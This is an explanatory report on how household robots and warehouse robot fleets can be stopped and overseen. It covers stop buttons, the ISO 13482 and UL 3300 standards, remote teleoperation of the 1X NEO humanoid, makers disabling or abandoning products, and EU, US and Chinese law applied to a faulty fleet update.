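A factory can restrict who comes near a robot, but in a home anyone who lives there or visits may be near it. A toddler may press the stop button for fun, which is harmless, but might then restart the robot when it isn't safe. Someone who has fallen can't reach a button on a robot's back. A cat may trigger so many protective stops that the owner looks for a way to turn them off. Stopping on stairs is itself risky, because a robot that cuts its power halfway down may fall on someone below.

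The safety distances that engineers use can also be too short for children. A robot may need one second to stop, and in that time an adult walks 1.6 metres, but a running child can cover 3 metres. In a flat, the child may come round a door frame only one metre from the robot.

Homes have no safety officer to notice that a stop has failed, and most owners will never test one. Take the failure rate from the earlier fleet example, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a robot that works two hours a day for five years, or 3,650 hours. By then the chance that its stop is broken is

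5 × 10⁻⁷ × 3,650 ≈ 0.18%

In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, about 18 would have a stop button that had failed without anyone knowing. Averaged over the five years, about one press in 1,100 would fail. With a monthly test, one in 67,000 would. The maker could get most of this benefit by having the robot prompt its owner to press the button once a month and do no chores until the owner does. A cheap household robot may well have a higher failure rate than an industrial one, which would make the test even more useful.

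### What ISO 13482 and UL 3300 ask for

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. The edition in force in mid-2026 is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, and deals with emergency stops, user interfaces, and limits on speed and force. A second edition was awaiting approval as a final draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

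An earlier draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), fits a modern household much better. It covers stopping functions, preventing an unintended restart, moving a robot in an emergency, wireless controls and protection against unauthorised use. It also covers robots with several command devices, which would apply to a family with three phones and a voice interface. A binding annex sets out how well each safety function has to perform. This depends partly on whether a person could avoid the harm, so the requirements should be stricter for a robot that works around a toddler than for one around adults.

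The draft builds on standards written for machinery, including ISO 13850 on emergency stops. A footnote tells designers to consider whether the figures on approach speeds and body measurements suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". If the figures don't suit them, the draft leaves the maker to find better ones.

Most robots now in homes fall outside the draft, because it excludes toys as well as the cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own appliance standards. It also doesn't apply to robots built before its publication, so it won't cover the first humanoids sold to households.

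UL 3300 is a North American standard for robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain. UL (2020), the American safety company behind it, first issued it as an outline that focused on movement, fire and shock, the kinds of people who use the robot, and its surroundings. In May 2021 a task group finished deciding which robots on a list of candidates the standard should cover, Dayal (2021) noted in the US consumer safety regulator's *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*.

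The scope of the current edition of UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), includes commercial robots that run without a trained person stepping in. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that such a robot must cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse. A child riding on the robot is surely foreseeable. But the examples in the same organization's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) are restaurants, grocery stores and banks, where an employee is usually close enough to call.

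### NEO, a humanoid for the home

The American-Norwegian company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X (2026) began full-scale production in California in April, with the capacity to make 10,000 robots a year, and planned to start customer deliveries in 2026. The first robots went to its own laboratory and to tests in homes.

1X's *NEO* lists the robot as 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and 66 pounds (30 kg), with a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. NEO can also run at up to 6.2 m/s, which is faster than it needs to move in a home. 1X relies heavily on making contact harmless. The body is soft, the joints have no pinch points, and the tendons that drive them let a person push them back. The company puts NEO's head injury criterion, a measure of how badly a blow could injure the brain, below 250, while US car crash tests allow up to 700. The figure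 means little without the speed at which 1X measured it. Padding also doesn't help if the robot drops a load on someone's foot, and NEO can carry 25 kg.

1X's list of NEO's features and specifications includes no stop button. This doesn't show that NEO lacks one, but a buyer should ask where it is and whether the robot sits down before losing power. Stopping another humanoid, AgiBot's X2, can be awkward. According to AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide*, an emergency stop means using the hand controller to switch the joints to zero torque. In a normal shutdown, the user holds the robot by a handle on its back or props it against a chair while it goes limp. A frail person living alone couldn't hold or prop up the robot, and a visitor wouldn't know where the controller was.

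*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes a robot that owners can tell to start a chore with a button or a spoken command. NEO also recognises when somebody is addressing it, so that it responds only when appropriate. This is sensible for conversation, but a guest who screams "stop!" without using the robot's name might not count as addressing it. The word "stop" should work from anyone, in any tone, even if film dialogue sometimes stops the robot needlessly. Stopping NEO by voice would still be slow. If shouting takes one second and recognition another, NEO walks 2.8 metres before it begins to brake.

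BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can end scheduled tasks in the app at any time. Finding the phone, unlocking it and tapping the right place may take ten seconds, long enough for NEO to walk 14 metres. The app is therefore useful for cancelling the laundry from the office, but too slow to keep the robot from injuring someone's hand.

Owners can't count on the battery running out either, because NEO plugs itself in when it needs charging. Unplugging the charger would stop a NEO that doesn't respond to commands, but only hours later, since a charge lasts about four hours.

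### When a stranger may look and steer

For chores that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who guides the robot using a VR headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and then let them in by voice or phone. Lighted rings where NEO's ears would be change colour while the expert is connected. The owner can also steer the robot from anywhere in the world, so a suspicious partner could use it to watch the home with the same view as the expert.

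The rings are a good idea, but they also signal the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention. A babysitter may not know which colour means that a person is watching, and a blind resident needs a sound.

1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter. Reports differ on how much monitoring and data use owners can refuse. Ynetnews' *NEO* said in launch week that buyers have to let human workers watch. SMARTmania's later report says that owners can forbid 1X to use their data for training at any time. The later report probably reflects the current terms, but refusing to share training data is a separate decision from refusing the expert.

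Good terms don't guarantee that people will follow them. In 2020, development models of iRobot's Roomba vacuum photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers labeling the images in Venezuela shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. SMARTmania reports that the companies involved called this a breach of contract.

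Having an expert steer the robot does not guarantee safety. In one of the first trials by a journalist, a person steered NEO throughout, and the robot still nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The experts may also be busy. If 10,000 owners each book one hour a week, 1X needs 250 people working 40 hours a week with no gaps between sessions.

If the connection drops during a session, the robot is left holding whatever the expert had it pick up. NEO should then put the object down and stand still or sit, and it must be able to do this without help. 1X has initially blocked cooking, which removes the worst cases, such as the robot holding a pan of hot oil.

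1X says that a computer inside NEO handles safety-critical functions, perception and decisions without relying heavily on the cloud, so its safety functions should keep working when the Wi-Fi fails. However, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers to complete a task on its own, according to SMARTmania, so at least some chores may stop. Without any connection, neither the expert nor an owner who is out can reach the robot. NEO also has 5G, so an owner who wants to shut out 1X can't necessarily do it by switching off the router.

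### When the owner loses the robot

A household can also lose a working robot when its maker shuts down the servers it depends on. Moxie, a small talking robot for children, cost $799. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie relied on language models in the cloud for conversation, so it would stop talking without servers. Embodied's technical staff then prepared a final update that lets the robot use a program called OpenMoxie on the owner's computer. Parents could keep Moxie working if they were able to set up a server and their robot received the update before the company's servers shut down.

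Neato's vacuums lost less when their cloud service ended, because their basic function runs on the machine, while Embodied's robot relied on a data centre. Vorwerk, Neato's German parent company, closed it in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years. In October 2025, after about half that time, Vorwerk told owners that the service was ending, and blamed changed security standards and regulations. The vacuums still clean when someone presses the button on top, but the app no longer controls them.

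Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, described a more deliberate case in a blog post in 2025. He noticed that his iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending data to its maker, and blocked that traffic while still allowing updates. A few days later the vacuum wouldn't start. The service centre found nothing wrong and returned it, and it worked for a few more days before failing again. This happened several times before the warranty ran out. Narayanan then took the vacuum apart and found a record of a remote command from the moment it had stopped working. When he reversed the change the command had made, the vacuum started again.

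This is one owner's account, and a log entry doesn't show whether a person or an automatic rule sent the command, or why. But his account fits what happened at the service centre, where nobody was blocking the traffic. If he is right, the maker could disable a machine he had paid for without telling him or its own repair staff.

Makers sometimes have a good reason to disable a product. After batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire, the company announced an update in December 2016 that would stop the remaining American phones from charging. The mobile operator Verizon at first refused to send it, because some customers had no other phone to call for help. The same conflict is more serious with a robot that helps someone out of bed. The maker could reasonably disable the robot's arms and still let it fetch a telephone. The maker should also announce the change, give the reason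 and name someone to whom the owner can object.

### After the maker has gone

When a maker closes, nobody collects accident reports. If a worn part burns ten people in ten cities, each family knows only about its own accident. Nobody is left to organise a recall, receive a warning about a security flaw or sign a software fix either. Since robots normally accept only signed updates, even a skilled owner may be unable to install one. If the maker's internet address lapses, someone else can register it, and robots that still connect to that address will reach a stranger's server.

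Control can also pass to a new owner. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to hand the company to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots. iRobot said the app and the robots would keep working. That is much better for customers than closure, but households had no say in who would send software to their robots.

Hardware wears out too. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives for 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that makes 2,000 movements a day at normal load would reach its limit in less than three years. 1X now advertises one-day replacement, but it makes NEO's motors, batteries and transmissions itself, so owners would struggle to buy the parts elsewhere if it closed. A NEO with worn leg tendons might be more dangerous than one that no longer starts.

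A maker could deposit its code, repair manuals and signing keys with a trustee, who would release them if the maker stopped supporting the robot. However, publishing the keys would let anyone sign an update for every robot. A safer option would be a last official update that lets each owner approve software for their own robot by pressing a button on it. The maker has to prepare that update while it still has engineers and money. Embodied released its update only after it had announced its closure.

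Home robots also need a different rule from warehouse robots for lost signals. If a robot could move only while receiving a regular "heartbeat" signal from the maker's server, it would stop working permanently when the maker closed down. A home robot should need the heartbeat only during remote sessions and keep its basic functions without a network the rest of the time. A buyer can test this during the return period by cutting every connection, including the mobile one, for a weekend and checking whether the robot still starts, stops, sits down and charges.

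## What does the law require of fleet operators and makers?

European law requires a working stop on almost every robot, and American law makes employers protect workers from the robots they use. Neither expressly requires a way to stop a whole fleet. China is only starting to write binding rules for humanoids.

### The EU's rules for each machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Robots put on the market before then stay under the directive it replaces. The regulation covers most machines but excludes household appliances such as robot vacuums, which fall under rules for electrical and radio equipment.

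The safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation include at least one emergency stop on each machine, unless a stop device wouldn't reduce the risk. The stop has to work in every operating mode and stay in force until someone releases it, much as in ISO 13850. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

The closest the law comes to requiring a fleet stop is a rule for machines designed to work together. Their stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. The rule clearly covers a conveyor that feeds a robot arm. It might also cover three hundred carriers under one fleet manager, but their maker could argue that stopping one carrier doesn't make the others any more dangerous.

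Annex III requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts from the machine, and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only while able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

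These rules suit one supervisor with one machine. It makes sense for a supervisor to see the area before restarting a machine, but the rule also requires this before stopping one, and nobody can look at 300 places before pressing a fleet-wide stop. A maker could avoid the problem by treating the fleet-wide stop as a separate emergency function, though the regulation doesn't mention one.

The old directive requires an automatic stop whenever a wireless control signal is lost. The new regulation requires only that a lost or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so a carrier robot could move out of a lift doorway before stopping.

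Annex III also requires protection against accidental or deliberate corruption. Connecting another device to a robot must not create a hazard, and the maker must identify and protect the software and data on which safety depends. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running and must record changes to it. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks.

### When a change makes a machine new

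A "substantial modification" makes whoever carries it out the manufacturer in law, with a new safety assessment to do. The change can be physical or digital, and it has to meet all of these conditions:

- The original maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

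Suppose a warehouse installs its own software to raise its carriers' top speed, which means they have to detect people from further away. If the faster speed requires a new scanner and a change to the safety controller, the warehouse becomes the manufacturer of the modified carriers. If the old scanner reaches far enough and only a setting changes, the warehouse probably doesn't become the manufacturer.

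An update that the original maker planned doesn't meet the definition, even if it turns out badly. The maker must still keep the robots compliant and be able to trace each version of safety software for five years after uploading it.

### Security flaws and human oversight

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively using. Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. The duty covers products already on the market, but makers would probably not have had to report the flaws that researchers demonstrated at Unitree, Pudu and DJI under the rule on flaws,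 because there was no known attack.

For products sold on or after 11 December 2027, makers must patch flaws without delay and free of charge during a support period that is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from new features, so that a warehouse can install a patch without also installing a new route planner.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can oversee a "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. They must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

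The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour, which could include fleet-management software that also directs human pickers.

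In May 2026, negotiators reportedly agreed to stop applying the AI Act directly to machinery and to let the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. The 2028 date may therefore not apply to robot makers, so they need to check the amended text before planning for it.

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this requirement covers a person-detection model that was trained before the robot left the factory and no longer changes.

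### Employers and makers in the United States

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules that bind employers, not robot makers. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must also show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard.

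Voluntary standards aren't law, but OSHA can use them to show that the industry knew of a hazard and how to reduce it. One such standard is R15.06-2025, the American version of the new ISO 10218, which covers industrial robot arms. A companion standard, R15.08, covers mobile robots. OSHA's maximum fine in 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

The lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires people who service or maintain a machine to isolate it from its energy sources first. Push buttons and other control circuits don't count as isolation. The rule generally doesn't cover normal production, unless a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone.

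Locking out the carrier under repair doesn't keep the fleet's other carriers out of the aisle. An employer might have to provide a barrier under the general duty even if the lockout rule doesn't require one.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal body responsible for household robots. It has no mandatory standard for humanoids in homes, and the UL 3300 standard is voluntary. Makers, importers and sellers must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, although they may first investigate for up to ten working days. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their promises about privacy or security.

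### China's proposals for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry, MIIT, proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December. According to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote*, the public can comment on whether to start the work, not on a final legal text, and drafters then have 18 months to write each standard.

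The proposal that got the most attention is an ethics standard. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that users would be able to switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and that the robot would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is on. Each robot would also need a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which would help investigators trace a faulty batch.

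The emotional-mode switch would end a style of conversation but would not physically stop the robot, so one carrying a patient could keep walking with the mode off. Requirements for stopping the motors would fit better in the proposed standards on electrical and mechanical safety. The other proposals cover chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and device management, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

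China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines on 30 November that come closer to calling for a way to stop robots. Developers should provide for manual intervention so people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). For robots that keep learning, developers also have to consider how the learning affects human oversight and define when a person must confirm an action, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. A major technical update calls for a new risk assessment, according to ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. But the guidelines are for research and development and, according to N1, are not a mandatory product standard.

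China has also released six recommended standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, planning, motion control, manipulation and simulated tests, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026).

Makers will build many robots before the mandatory standards are ready. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, Global Times reports. At that rate, makers would build another 150,000 during the 18 months it takes to draft the standards. From 29 December, exporters also need licences for certain legged robots and for specified joints and software. A foreign operator should ask its supplier whether this affects spare parts and updates.

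### One update, 300 robots and a broken foot

Suppose a warehouse buys 300 carriers in spring 2027. That summer the maker sends all of them a faulty update that makes them ignore the fleet manager's pause command. A supervisor tries to pause the fleet so a worker can fetch a fallen box. When the worker steps out from behind a rack, a carrier's scanner detects her too late, and the carrier breaks her foot. She spends a night in hospital and misses two weeks of work. No intruder is involved, and the stop buttons still work.

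The table applies the rules to a warehouse in Germany and one in the United States.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The employer makes the site safe and has the carriers inspected. The maker corrects or recalls them if they break the machinery rules | The employer removes the hazard. OSHA has no recall power over the maker |
| Who must report | The employer tells its accident insurer within three days. The maker immediately tells the authorities if the carriers present a risk | The employer tells OSHA within 24 hours of the hospital admission |
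| Who pays for the injury | The accident insurer, which can try to recover its costs from the maker | Workers' compensation, whose insurer can usually do the same |
| What else the worker can claim | Damages from the maker, but normally not from the employer | The same, under state law |
| Who pays for the standstill | Whoever the contract says | Whoever the contract says |

The maker would mainly argue that a pause is not a safety function. VDA 5050 excludes safety requirements, and the carriers' protective and emergency stops were intact. If the maker warned the warehouse in the manual never to rely on a pause to protect people, much of the blame would fall on the employer for sending the worker in without a barrier.

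That defence is weaker if the maker used the same command for the supervisory function's remote stop, because the update would then have disabled something that the Machinery Regulation requires. A court might also ask whether a pause counts as a "stop command", which nothing may prevent from working. The regulation doesn't settle this.

The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not require a report, because no attacker used a flaw. But its definition of a severe incident includes damage to a product's ability to protect the availability of important functions, so a cautious maker might report anyway. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply in summer 2027.

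The worker's claim against the maker would be easier under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. If a maker's own update caused the defect, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was fine when sold. The directive also stops countries from capping a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, which matters for fleets. The old rules allowed a cap of €70 million or more.

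The directive doesn't entitle the warehouse to compensation for lost business. If the 300 carriers stand still for three days while the maker prepares a fix, the operator's contract and insurance determine who bears the cost, and the contract may limit the maker's share to a small part of the rental fee.

### Where the rules are silent

None of these rules specifies how quickly a fleet must stop or what share of its robots must respond. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker can prove that each carrier has a good stop button without showing that anyone can halt all 300. It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a mixed fleet. If a warehouse operator combines robots and fleet-management software from different companies into one installation for its own use, it may become the manufacturer of the whole.

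No rule described here requires a maker to try an update on a few robots before releasing it to the rest. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to patch without delay may discourage this, although a short staged rollout should be compatible with it.

The biggest gap is in warning other operators. If the same update reached 40 American warehouses, the injured worker's employer would have to tell OSHA, but OSHA's rules would not require either the employer or the maker to warn the other 39. By contrast, Zoox had to file a recall report for its 105 robotaxis with the road safety regulator. In the EU, the maker's report to the authorities could lead to a wider warning, but only if someone judges that the robots present a risk.

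A mass halt that hurts nobody is even less likely to become public. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, may require larger machinery makers and some logistics companies to report a serious outage even if no attack caused it, but these reports normally go to the authorities, not to other customers. Regulators also have less leverage over these fleets than over vehicles on the road. China could freeze robotaxi permits after the stoppage in Wuhan, but a warehouse in the EU or the United States generally needs no comparable permit to run a robot fleet.
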